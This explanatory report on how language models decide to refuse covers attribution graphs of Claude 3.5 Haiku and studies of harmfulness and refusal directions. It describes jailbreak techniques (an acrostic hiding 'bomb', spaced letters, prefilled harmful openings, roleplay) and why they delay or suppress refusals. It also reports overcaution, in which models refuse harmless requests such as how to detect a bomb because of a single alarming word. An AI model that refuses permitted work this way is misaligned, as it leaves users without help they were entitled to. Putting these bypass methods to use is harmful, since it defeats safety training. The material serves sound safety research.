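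A probe may also be detecting the word that comes next. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed the model just before it first mentioned a wrong one. The probes identified the candidate the model was about to mention 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the model's activity at such a point with activity from just before another candidate. This changed the next candidate the model named in 70% of cases and the final answer in 0.5%.

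They found the opposite in Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions like those in MMLU-Redux. The probes predicted the final answer much better than the option the model would mention next, even before it had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not simply computing the correct answer from the question. The tasks, models and probes all differed between the two experiments, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

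## Refusals decided before the first word

A model can also decide to refuse a request before it writes anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals very often begin with "I", because its safety training taught it to open them with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues could study the decision to refuse by making an attribution graph for that one token. To refuse, the model has to recognise what the user is asking for, but it doesn't need to plan a later word, since "I" is the next one.

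### From "make" and "bomb" to "I"

When a user asks "How do I make a bomb?", the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with "make" to activate "making a bomb" features, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features that mark the text as a request from a human to an assistant, these activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which makes the model more likely to begin its reply with "I".

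The verb in a request matters because a question about a dangerous topic can be harmless. In Anthropic's April 2025 notes, Chen and Lindsey report that Claude answers a question about how to detect a bomb by advising the user not to touch anything suspicious and to call the emergency services.

Claude can also refuse without "making a bomb" features, as it did when prompts spelled out "B O M B". Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelled-out word resembles tricks that Claude learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence of this.

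When one of these prompts asked how to detect a bomb, Claude replied that it does not provide advice about creating explosives, so the researchers traced where the word "creating" came from. The graph suggests that Claude combined the idea of a bomb with a tendency to name something it would refuse to do. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying "bomb", Claude instead declined to help with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups". When they suppressed the refusal features, it correctly named the topic as bomb detection. So Claude seems to have decided to refuse early, before it had settled what it was refusing or planned much of what it would say.

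### A danger the prompt does not mention

Claude will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The prompt mentions neither the gas nor any danger.

In the graph for this refusal, features for "bleach", "ammonia" and cleaning activate features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals. These activate harmful-request features, then features for an assistant refusing, and finally features for saying "I". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing one group at a time:

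- Without the features for the danger, the later steps towards refusal weakened and Claude wrote the advertisement. It eventually added a warning, because the researchers had not suppressed anything at the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own reply.
- Without the harmful-request features, Claude did not refuse at once. But it still represented the danger, and it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement.
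- Without the features for a conversation between a human and an assistant, it opened with a warning. Normally these features and the refusal features hold back other features for warning the user, perhaps because training so strongly favoured a standard apology.

Suppressing the danger features removed the refusal, so they must have been active before the reply began. The model may have needed little inference to recognise the danger, because the hazard is well known and it could have recalled it as a fact about the pair of chemicals without reasoning about chemistry.

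### How separate harms come to trigger one refusal

Requests about bomb-making and toxic cleaning products lead to the same kind of features, although the subjects have little in common. To see how, Lindsey and colleagues took a general harmful-request feature and looked for the features that usually promote it, using estimated connection strengths that do not depend on a particular prompt. They found features for specific subjects, such as assassination and blackmail.

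The researchers then made attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a collection for testing refusals. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Claude refused, and they were strongly connected to one another. Some respond to a particular danger, such as a hacking backdoor, and are active mostly in ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. These features feed into others that respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation with an assistant.

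This suggests that the model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that later training connects them to general harmful-request features, which trigger refusals. Lindsey and colleagues add that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. This is weak support by itself, because such data contains few conversations in which an assistant refuses, so a dictionary could miss the features even if the model had them.

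Studies of models without safety training are more informative. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) separated harmful from harmless requests along a single direction in 12 small models. These included base models, which have had only pretraining, and models whose ability to refuse had been removed. The information is evidently present before a model learns to refuse and remains after that ability is removed. As with any probe, this doesn't show that a base model treats the requests differently.

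### What it means to recognise harm in time

For a refusal to begin at the next token, the model has to recognise the harm in time, which involves both position and layer. Suppose the model is processing position i and is about to write the next token. It recognises the harm at position p and layer r, and its refusal features act at position i and layer f. Recognition is in time only if

p ≤ i and r < f.

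Both conditions follow from how a transformer passes information between positions and layers. An attention head in layer 20 reads the input to layer 20 at an earlier position, so it cannot use anything layer 30 computed at that position.

Suppose a model has 40 layers and its refusal features act in layer 25. If it represents "making a bomb" at the word "bomb" by layer 15, attention can carry this to the last token of the prompt before layer 25. If the representation appears only in layer 35, it is too late for the refusal features to use it. Waiting for the next token would not help by itself, because layer 25 still could not read what was added at "bomb" in layer 35. The model would need to recognise the request at an earlier layer, perhaps with the help of something it had written in the meantime.

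The table is a schematic of how a refusal of the direct request could meet both conditions. The order of the steps follows the graph, but the division into early, middle and late layers is only illustrative.

| Layers | "make" | "bomb" | Line breaks after the question | Last token before the reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | making something | bombs and weapons | | a human is asking an assistant |
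| Middle | | making a bomb | harmful request | harmful request, then refusal |
| Late | | | | say "I" |

The line breaks between the user's message and the start of the reply have a column because Lindsey and colleagues noticed that harmful-request features are often active there. Claude also stored its candidate rhymes at a line break. In both cases, the model can collect information at a token with little meaning of its own and use it at later positions.

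*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a similar sequence in open chat models. The early and middle layers compute whether to refuse. The middle layers write the result into the residual stream, where attention spreads it across token positions, and later layers use it to produce the refusal.

A disguised request can fail the first condition. When a user hid "bomb" in the initials of other words, Claude needed that word to recognise the request but had not yet written it. A model can also meet both conditions and still comply, because recognising harm is only part of refusing.

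### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Researchers at first treated recognising a harmful request and refusing it as one signal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) defines a direction as the difference between a model's average activity on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction at every layer and position largely stopped chat models from refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. It was natural to assume the direction represented harmfulness.

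Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the prompt lacks the formatting tokens that normally follow the user's message. The model has already processed the whole instruction before it reaches those tokens, so something that matters for refusing must often happen there.

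"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" compared a model's activity at the last token of the instruction with its activity at the last token of the whole prompt. The useful cases were the model's mistakes, in which it accepted harmful instructions or refused harmless ones. When the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activity at the end of the instruction resembled its activity for other harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, it resembled the activity for harmless instructions that the model accepted. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier token therefore seems to represent whether the instruction is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse.

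The two positions give different directions, which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 0 means unrelated. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two directions would have different effects.

In one experiment, researchers told a model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, allowing it to answer only "Certainly" or "No". It normally answered "No". With the harmfulness direction added, it answered "Certainly", meaning that the request could cause harm. With the refusal direction added instead, it still answered "No".

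The second result is ambiguous, because a refusal direction might also promote the word "No". The same question about a bomb is more informative, because the model normally answered "Certainly" and Zhao and colleagues show the refusal direction changing this to "No". A direction that represented harmfulness should not make a model deny that a bomb could cause harm. When a reader objected that answering "No" is not really declining to answer, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work superficially, by triggering the wording of a refusal.

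### The same split in Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic published preliminary work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found a similar separation in a task where the model doesn't openly refuse. The researchers wrote 129 two-choice questions, and Claude answered them all correctly. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, Claude's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

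A feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one for about 93% of the questions, so Claude usually represented the right answer. But the attention heads that normally fetch the right option no longer favoured it reliably, because a refusal feature interacted with features that detect harm and lowered the heads' attention scores.

That refusal feature is usually active when Claude detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing it alone brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not consistently restore accuracy, perhaps because the model's assessment of harm is spread over more features and layers. When the researchers instead made the wrong option look more harmful to the model, accuracy rose to 81%.

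The base model answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement. This response to harm therefore seems to come from later training, although the researchers do not rule out that the base model already had an unused version of the mechanism.

### Several ways to refuse

Refusal may be more varied than a single direction suggests. The influential features in Claude fell loosely into several groups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies 11 directions that produce different kinds of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds separate directions for refusing for safety and refusing because the model lacks the knowledge. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more and also affected the reason they gave. The increase in refusals was large in Llama and smaller in Gemma.

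These findings are consistent with the 2024 result if many features feed into a shared signal, since removing that signal would then disable them all. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) supports this with evidence that refusals of harmful requests share one direction. Mistaken refusals of safe requests have directions that vary by task, so removing a single direction does not cleanly correct them.

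*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing a single direction does not separate refusal from general abilities as cleanly in reasoning models as it does in ordinary chat models. Reasoning models also have more time to recognise harm, because they can do so at any token of the reasoning and still refuse in the first word of the answer.

### Why a model can recognise harm and still comply

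If pretraining supplies the concepts of harm and later training connects them to refusal, the connection can fail while the concepts stay intact. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing, but their internal harmfulness signal barely changed. Some of the prompts people use to get round safety training also weaken the refusal signal more than the harmfulness signal.

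A separate program could therefore use the model's own judgement of harm to block a request that the model would otherwise accept. Zhao and colleagues built such a program, called Latent Guard. It correctly identified 75% of the harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe text.

This would not catch every attack, because the judgement of harm can fail too. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five families of models and examined three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B. One kind suppressed only the refusal signal in the prompt, a second suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and a third suppressed both. The second kind is hard for any simple account to explain, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active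 before the reply began.

The two directions are not equally separate at every depth. In Llama-3.1-8B they are most alike around layer 12 and move apart in layers 20 to 28. Chua and colleagues suggest that attacks exploit this gap, and they trained models to close it. For a harmful prompt, part of their training loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref).

Here p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the model's activity matches each direction at the relevant token, and m is the level that both should reach. If m is 0.5, a model with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it because refusal activity is below m. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises activity along either direction so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

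The training cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its original level in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula raises the two signals together but does not itself make one cause the other. The researchers also trained the models directly on the text of refusals and applied a similar loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to a closer link between harmfulness and refusal in the prompt.

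Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *LLM-VA*, also find that a model's decision to answer a request is nearly unrelated to its judgement that the request is safe. They trace two opposite errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, to this separation, and they edit the model's weights to align the decision with the judgement. If they are right, simply making a model more inclined to refuse would reduce the first error but increase the second.

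## A harmful request recognised only after the answer had begun

Claude could refuse to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia because the prompt named both chemicals, even though it didn't mention the danger. In another case study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a four-word phrase whose initials spell "bomb" and asked it to put the initials together and explain how to make one. The word itself wasn't in the prompt. This is a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model to do something its safety training should prevent.

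The jailbreak only partly worked. Claude wrote "BOMB", followed by a sentence that began to explain how to make one. It then started a new sentence with "However" and refused to go into detail. When a user asks the same thing directly, Claude refuses from the first word.

The model could decode the word, yet it refused only after it had begun to answer. To find out why, the researchers made attribution graphs for several tokens of the reply.

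### Spelling a word without representing it

"BOMB" was the first token of Claude's reply, so Claude had to produce all four letters in a single forward pass. The graph for that token contains several parallel paths. One begins at "Babies", the first word of the phrase. Features for that word combine with features for taking the initials of words to promote tokens that begin with B. Other words in the phrase have similar paths for their own initials. The paths meet only at the output, and the letters do not combine into a representation of the word "bomb" anywhere in the graph. In the direct request, features for bombs and weapons respond as soon as Claude reads that word.

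Separate paths can still produce the right word. Suppose, for example, that each path adds 2 to the score of every token with that path's letter in the right place, and the model has only four tokens to choose from.

| Token | B first | O second | M third | B fourth | Score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOMB | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 85.3% |
| TOMB | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 11.5% |
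| BOOM | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.6% |
| BULB | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.6% |

The model turns scores into probabilities with

p(token) = e^score(token) / Σ e^score, summed over all tokens,

so "BOMB" gets e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶ + e⁴ + e⁴), or 85.3%. It wins easily, although no path contains any information about which word the letters make. The letters come together only in the final scores. Harmful-request features act in earlier layers and cannot read those scores, so they have nothing to respond to.

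Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude "doesn't know what it plans to say until it actually says it". It therefore cannot yet recognise that the request is harmful. In the couplet, by contrast, Claude represented "rabbit" a whole line before it wrote the word.

The real graph is less tidy than the example. One group of features for the letter B did not make "BOMB" more likely, which surprised the researchers. This fits Claude's mistakes, since it almost always got the first three letters right but wrote something like "BOMH" or "BOMOB" about 10% of the time.

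These mistakes are useful evidence because they don't depend on the transcoder. The graph alone is weak evidence that Claude had no representation of the word, since an error node could hide one. But a model that already represented the word "bomb" and was only writing it out would be unlikely to produce "BOMH". The mistakes make the researchers' account more plausible, though they don't prove that the representation was missing every time Claude spelled the word correctly.

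Models can also combine initials internally before writing them. Ameisen and colleagues had their 18-layer research model complete the acronym for an invented National Digital Analytics Group. In the resulting graph, features for the separate initials lead to features for saying "DA" and then to features for saying "DAG", alongside direct paths to the output. Representing the whole string in advance would not necessarily have helped Claude recognise the request, because Claude needed the concept of a bomb, and a feature that promotes a particular token need not activate anything about the token's meaning.

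### Why writing the word was not enough

Once "BOMB" is in the text, Claude can read it like any other word, and features related to bombs become active. Yet Claude next wrote "To make a bomb". The graphs for those tokens suggest that it was mainly copying from earlier text and following grammar, and they contain no strong path towards a refusal.

The researchers looked for features related to harmful requests or refusals at the "BOMB" token and found two plausible ones, but these reached only about 30% and 10% of their maximum activation on the direct request. Two others were active at around 2% just before the reply began.

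Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude had identified the topic as bombs and registered that the user wanted instructions for something, but had not combined the two into a request for bomb-making instructions. The user asks how to "make one" before Claude has identified what "one" refers to. To recognise the request at "BOMB", Claude's attention heads would have to attend to those earlier words and combine them with the new topic. In the direct question, "make" and "bomb" are almost next to each other, and the "making a bomb" features are active before the reply begins.

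In the disguised case, these features became active only once Claude itself had rephrased the request. At the word "bomb" in "To make a bomb", both "making a bomb" features that had responded to the direct question reached roughly 80% of the activation they had shown on that question. Recognition therefore came too late to affect the token that followed "BOMB".

To test this explanation, the researchers activated one of the "making a bomb" features at "BOMB" to ten times the level it later reached in "To make a bomb". This activated harmful-request features and could make Claude refuse immediately. For comparison, they activated early-layer features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts, at a range of strengths. These sometimes made Claude refuse before the next sentence, but never raised the probability of an immediate refusal above 6%.

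A representation of the act of making a bomb had a much larger effect than a representation of bombs, which shows that Claude needed more than a stronger reminder of the topic. But the successful intervention was far stronger than anything in the normal run, so it shows that such a representation can trigger a refusal at that token, not that a normal strength would have been enough. It also worked only when the researchers let the attention patterns change in response.

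The intervention also does not explain why Claude failed to connect the topic to the request. The researchers suspect its attention heads, but the graphs cannot show why a head did not attend to "make one" or why the features that would have produced a refusal stayed mostly inactive. The researchers measured the weak activity at "BOMB" but inferred the failure of attention by comparing that activity with the direct request.

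### Finishing the sentence before refusing

By the time Claude had written "To make a bomb", it had at least partly recognised the request, but it still did not refuse. The table shows the reply from "BOMB" to the refusal.

| What Claude has just written | Activity the researchers report | What Claude does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "BOMB" | Two features for harmful requests or refusals, at about 30% and 10% of their level on the direct request | Almost never refuses |
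| "To make a bomb," | "Making a bomb" features at about 80% | Says "I" and refuses about 5% of the time |
| The verb after the comma | None given | Avoids giving specifics in about 30% of completions |
| The first ingredient | None given | Very probably continues the list until a comma or full stop |
| The full stop | Harmful-request and "new sentence" features | Writes "However" and refuses |

Lindsey and colleagues describe two competing tendencies after "To make a bomb,", refusing and completing the explanation that Claude has already begun. Completing it was more likely, but with slightly different versions of the prompt, Claude refused at this point with high probability.

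The 30% figure shows that Claude can back out mid-sentence if the grammar allows it. After the verb, the sentence needs an object, but Claude can supply a vague one, such as unspecified chemicals, and add that it will not say more. This is harder once it has named a particular ingredient. The researchers checked the plausible alternatives to each later token by hand, and nearly all continued the list.

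Anthropic's summary for general readers describes this as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. Once Claude begins a sentence, many features push it to continue consistently, even when it has detected that it should refuse. On this account, Claude recognised the danger well before the end of the sentence, where it was first able to refuse.

This is a reasonable reading of the probabilities, but the researchers do not report testing it by suppressing the features that supposedly kept the sentence going. Claude might instead have refused at that point because the growing list of ingredients made the danger clearer. The graph for "However" gives some evidence against that. It traces the harmful-request features back to bomb-making features that were active on Claude's own words "To make a bomb", so the reason to refuse was available most of a sentence before Claude refused.

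### The role of a new sentence

In the same graph, the harmful-request features combine with "new sentence" features, which respond to tokens such as full stops, to promote "However". One group of refusal features instead makes "However" less likely and promotes "I", as in Claude's usual refusals. Claude seems to have had two ways of refusing available, of which only "However" acknowledges the change of direction.

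The researchers tested what the new-sentence features contribute by setting them to zero in two versions of the experiment. When they froze attention, Claude mostly stopped saying "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond to the change, Claude continued to comply with the request.

The free version suggests that the refusal itself depends on the new-sentence features, through their effect on attention. The frozen version alone might have suggested that they affect only the wording of the refusal. At the start of a sentence, these features may help attention heads attend to the earlier evidence of harm. With attention frozen, the heads would keep attending to that evidence even when the features are off. Lindsey and colleagues do not identify which heads are involved or what those heads attend to, and they acknowledge that the key mechanism does not appear in their graphs.

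The result also means that the direct connections in the graph for "However" show how Claude chose between two openings for a refusal, but not why it refused at that point, which is the more important question for safety.

### A harmless question refused

In April 2025, Chen and Lindsey studied a prompt that makes the same request but spells the word as "B O M B". They chose it as a baseline for the acrostic, and expected Claude to refuse but to be somewhat closer to complying than with the plain question. Instead, Claude refused more readily than when the word was written normally.

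The clearest sign was how it responded when they changed "make" to "detect". The table compares its replies to the different versions.

| How the prompt gives the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As an ordinary word | Refuses at once | Gives safety advice |
| As separate letters | Refuses at once | Refuses, as if asked about creating explosives |
| As initials | Begins to answer, then refuses | Answers in full |

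The two disguises had opposite effects. Claude started to answer a harmful request and answered the harmless one normally when the word was hidden in an acrostic, but it refused both when the word was spelled out in separate letters. Even when asked the harmless question "How do I detect a B O M B?", it said that it does not give advice about creating explosives or weapons, and recommended a counsellor to anyone with thoughts of violence.

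The tendency to finish a sentence, which delayed the refusal in the acrostic case, may also have caused the misstatement. Once Claude has written "I do not provide", the sentence has to continue with something Claude refuses to do, which includes creating explosives but not detecting them. Chen and Lindsey point out that coherence therefore helps Claude continue a refusal as well as an answer. Their suppression tests on the word "creating" support this, since Claude named the topic correctly when they suppressed its tendency to refuse.

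### How the spaced letters complicate the explanation

In Chen and Lindsey's graph for the spaced letters, the path to the refusal generally ran directly from features for bombs to features for harmful requests, without a "making a bomb" step. This does not fit the rule suggested by the acrostic, that Claude answers questions about bombs until it recognises that the user wants to make one.

The missing link between topic and request can't fully explain why Claude continued with the acrostic but refused when the letters were spaced. In the acrostic, bomb features were active at "BOMB" but hardly activated the harmful-request features. With the spaced letters, bomb features seemed to activate the harmful-request features without help from "making a bomb".

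The topic by itself also does not explain why Claude refuses the prompt written in spaced letters. One of the bomb features that seemed to promote the refusal was even more active on the plain question about detecting a bomb, which Claude answers. The cause remains unknown. Chen and Lindsey guessed that Claude had learned in training to refuse such spellings, but they found no feature for obscured text to support this.

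Some evidence still supports the first explanation. Claude answered the acrostic question about detection without interruption, although it had written "BOMB" there too. If the word alone had caused the late refusal, we would expect Claude to refuse both times. It refused only when the reply went on to describe making a bomb, as the explanation predicts for acrostics. The explanation may be right about acrostics even if it is wrong as a general account of how Claude refuses requests about bombs.

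### Reading separate letters as a word

The two disguises also differ in when Claude can work out the hidden word. Separate letters appear next to each other in the user's message, so Claude may join them as it reads and have the word before its reply begins. In the acrostic case, Claude produced the word only as part of its reply.

Other models do rebuild words in this way. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), researchers took words that a model normally reads as one token and split them into two to five pieces. In 93.2% of cases, the model's activity at the last piece matched the original word in at least one layer.

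Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, went further and split whole questions into single characters. They gave these to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. At each character, they compared the model's activity with its vectors for known tokens and listed the five closest matches. They then calculated, for each layer,

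recovery = number of original tokens found in the lists / number of original tokens,

counting each different token once. If a question originally had eight different tokens and six of them appeared somewhere in the lists for a layer, recovery at that layer would be 0.75. In the best layer, average recovery ranged from 51% to 97%, depending on the model and the set of questions.

The models also used the recovered words. When Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from the activity at its characters, starting in an early layer, the models answered far fewer questions correctly. Starting in a late layer had little effect, presumably because the models had already used the words by then. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in early layers reduced both word recovery and accuracy.

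This makes it plausible that Claude had joined "B O M B" into a word before it replied. It would also help explain why the acrostic was different. Routinely joining neighbouring letters helps a model read text with typos and odd spacing, but collecting the initials of ordinary words is useful only when someone asks for it. However, none of these experiments involved Claude or harmful requests. They explain how Claude could have known the word before it replied, but not why spacing out the letters made it more likely to refuse.

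### One alarming word

Newer open models make a mistake much like the one Claude made when it treated a question about detection as a request for explosives. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added single harm-related words to unrelated prompts. In eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, adding such a word to the end of prompts that all eight had previously answered raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points.

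For one of the Qwen models, they also chose the ten words that shifted its internal activity most strongly towards refusal and added them to harmless prompts that the model had almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words, and in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the user's request. In a related test, the model could identify the word that didn't belong when asked about it in a separate chat, but it still refused more often when the prompt contained that word.

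So a single word can outweigh the rest of a request, and the refusal may describe a request that nobody made. This resembles Claude's reply about creating explosives. But it can't explain the effect of the spaces, because Claude gave a normal answer about detection when "bomb" appeared as an ordinary word.

In the same study, the change in the Qwen model's activity at the added word hardly predicted whether it would refuse, with a rank correlation of about 0.2, but the correlation rose to 0.65 at the last two tokens before the reply. An alarming word therefore seems to influence refusal in that model mainly by changing the activity where the reply begins. If Claude works similarly, a word that first appears after that point, as "BOMB" did, would come too late to have its main effect on refusal.

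In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration in six Qwen reasoning models. They measured how much each MLP raised the scores of words typical of refusals relative to words typical of compliance, and compared harmful with harmless prompts. While the models reasoned, probes could still detect whether the prompt was harmful, but the MLPs did little to promote a refusal. At the start of the answer, the MLPs' combined effect rose sharply to a median of 16.8 on the researchers' logarithmic scale. It was almost as large, at 13.9, when the models answered without reasoning.

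This partly follows from the method, since words that open a refusal are more likely at the start of an answer than in the middle of a line of reasoning. Weng and colleagues also took no measurements later in the answer, so their results can't show whether these models would be slow to refuse once they had begun answering. The results do support the distinction between recognising harm and acting on it, which also separates "To make a bomb" from "However" in Claude's reply.

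### Late refusals in other models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the acrostic experiment on another model. The evidence therefore comes from one model, released in October 2024, and one family of prompts. The tendency to finish a sentence before refusing has better support. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) found that Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that had begun a harmful sentence usually refused only after completing it.

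They then identified neurons whose activity correlated with the end of a sentence and changed their activity in two models with 4 billion parameters. Raising it from a quarter of normal to twice normal made immediate refusals more common. At four times normal, refusals became less common and the models wrote unrelated text instead. This is more direct evidence than the researchers had for Claude that ending a sentence makes a refusal easier. But the harmful subject was visible from the start in these experiments, so they did not test late recognition.

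A model may also recognise harm in the prompt and still fail to refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied prefilling, in which someone else supplies the opening words of the model's reply. In four models, probes detected harm in the prompt about as well when the models complied as when they refused. Strengthening the harm signal over the first half of the reply restored as many refusals as strengthening it throughout. Strengthening it in the second half had almost no effect, and strengthening it at the first token alone achieved only 9%.

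That last figure contrasts with the result in Claude, where activating one feature at "BOMB" could produce a refusal. The two interventions are hard to compare, because the researchers gave Claude a representation it lacked, at a very high strength. In the prefilled replies, the model already represented the harm, but this did not lead to a refusal.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) examined successful roleplay jailbreaks in three families of models. Internally, the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests where they read the request, but the distinction was weaker where the reply began. When the researchers reversed some of these internal changes, the models refused again. Unlike Claude when it began the acrostic reply, these models had the request in plain words from the start. A successful jailbreak therefore does not by itself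 show that a model recognised the request too late.

Late recognition may be fairly uncommon, because it requires a model to decode a disguised request well enough to answer it. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five open models on harmful requests in unusual written forms. With heavily encoded text, harmful answers almost disappeared, mainly because the models failed to understand the request far more often. A more capable model might understand the same text in time to refuse, or only after it had begun to answer, as Claude did.

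Attribution graphs could help tell these possibilities apart, but researchers outside Anthropic have hardly used them for this. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared graphs for harmless prompts and jailbreaks in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Only 4 of their 30 main jailbreaks succeeded. Success correlated with changes in the strongest paths through the graph (r = 0.46), but the estimate is very uncertain with so few successes. Removing the three most important features did not stop any of the four. The researchers did not test when the model recognised the harmful request. One of the four successful replies began by describing the model as responsible and ethical, then gave technical content.

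Reasoning models may behave differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered the acrostic without writing any reasoning first. A reasoning model can spell out the hidden word before its answer begins, in text the user may never see. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that the written reasoning affects the decision to refuse or comply in four open models. When the researchers fixed the reasoning and sampled several answers, that decision varied much less. In models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, small differences in the first sentence of their own reasoning could determine whether the model refused. Such a model might therefore commit to complying too early in its reasoning, much as Claude did in its answer, if it treats the acrostic as a harmless puzzle before it has put the letters together.

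## Making safety training last beyond the first words

In its reply to the acrostic, Claude recognised the harmful request late and then finished its sentence before refusing. A remedy for one delay may do nothing about the other.

### Safety training concentrated in the opening tokens

Researchers had described a weakness related to the second delay before anyone traced Claude's reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families with the base models behind them. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful instructions. Then they ran each pair of models over these answers and measured how much their predictions differed at every token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

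D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln[P(v) / Q(v)], summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

P is the chat model's set of probabilities for the next token and Q is the base model's. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "I" and "Sure". At the start of a reply, the chat model gives "I" 90% and "Sure" 10%, while the base model gives "I" 10% and "Sure" 90%. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If at a later token the chat model gives "I" 60% and "Sure" 40%, and the base model gives each 50%, the divergence is only about 0.02.

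In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens of the harmful answers than at later ones. Once such an answer is under way, the chat model's predictions are close to those of a model with no safety training.

The comparison reflects all of the chat models' training, not just their safety training, but two other results support the same conclusion. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". A refusal opening was therefore nearly enough to make a model without safety training look safe. Conversely, when the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

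Ordinary training does little to prevent this. People who write example replies have no reason to write one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so training never penalises what it would write after one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why safety training mainly changes the opening of a response. When training raises the probability p of the correct token, it pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A base model might give "I" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a refusal, so 1 − p is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfil your", it might already give "request" a probability of 0.98, so 1 − p is only 0.02. For the rest of the refusal, training relies on the model's existing tendency to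 continue as it began.

Their proof assumes that the later probabilities are close to 1. The probabilities measured in Llama models did rise sharply after the first few tokens, but Lyu and colleagues count values around 0.5 as high. At 0.5, the push from training is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why training favours the opening better than it explains why so little changes afterwards.

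### Training on replies that start badly

The remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed was to train on the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They used 256 such examples to train Llama-2-7B-Chat further, with k set to 0 half the time and to a random number from 1 to 100 otherwise. The loss was

0.2 · average[−log p(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 · average[−log p(usual reply | harmless request)].

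The second term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were.

| Test | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

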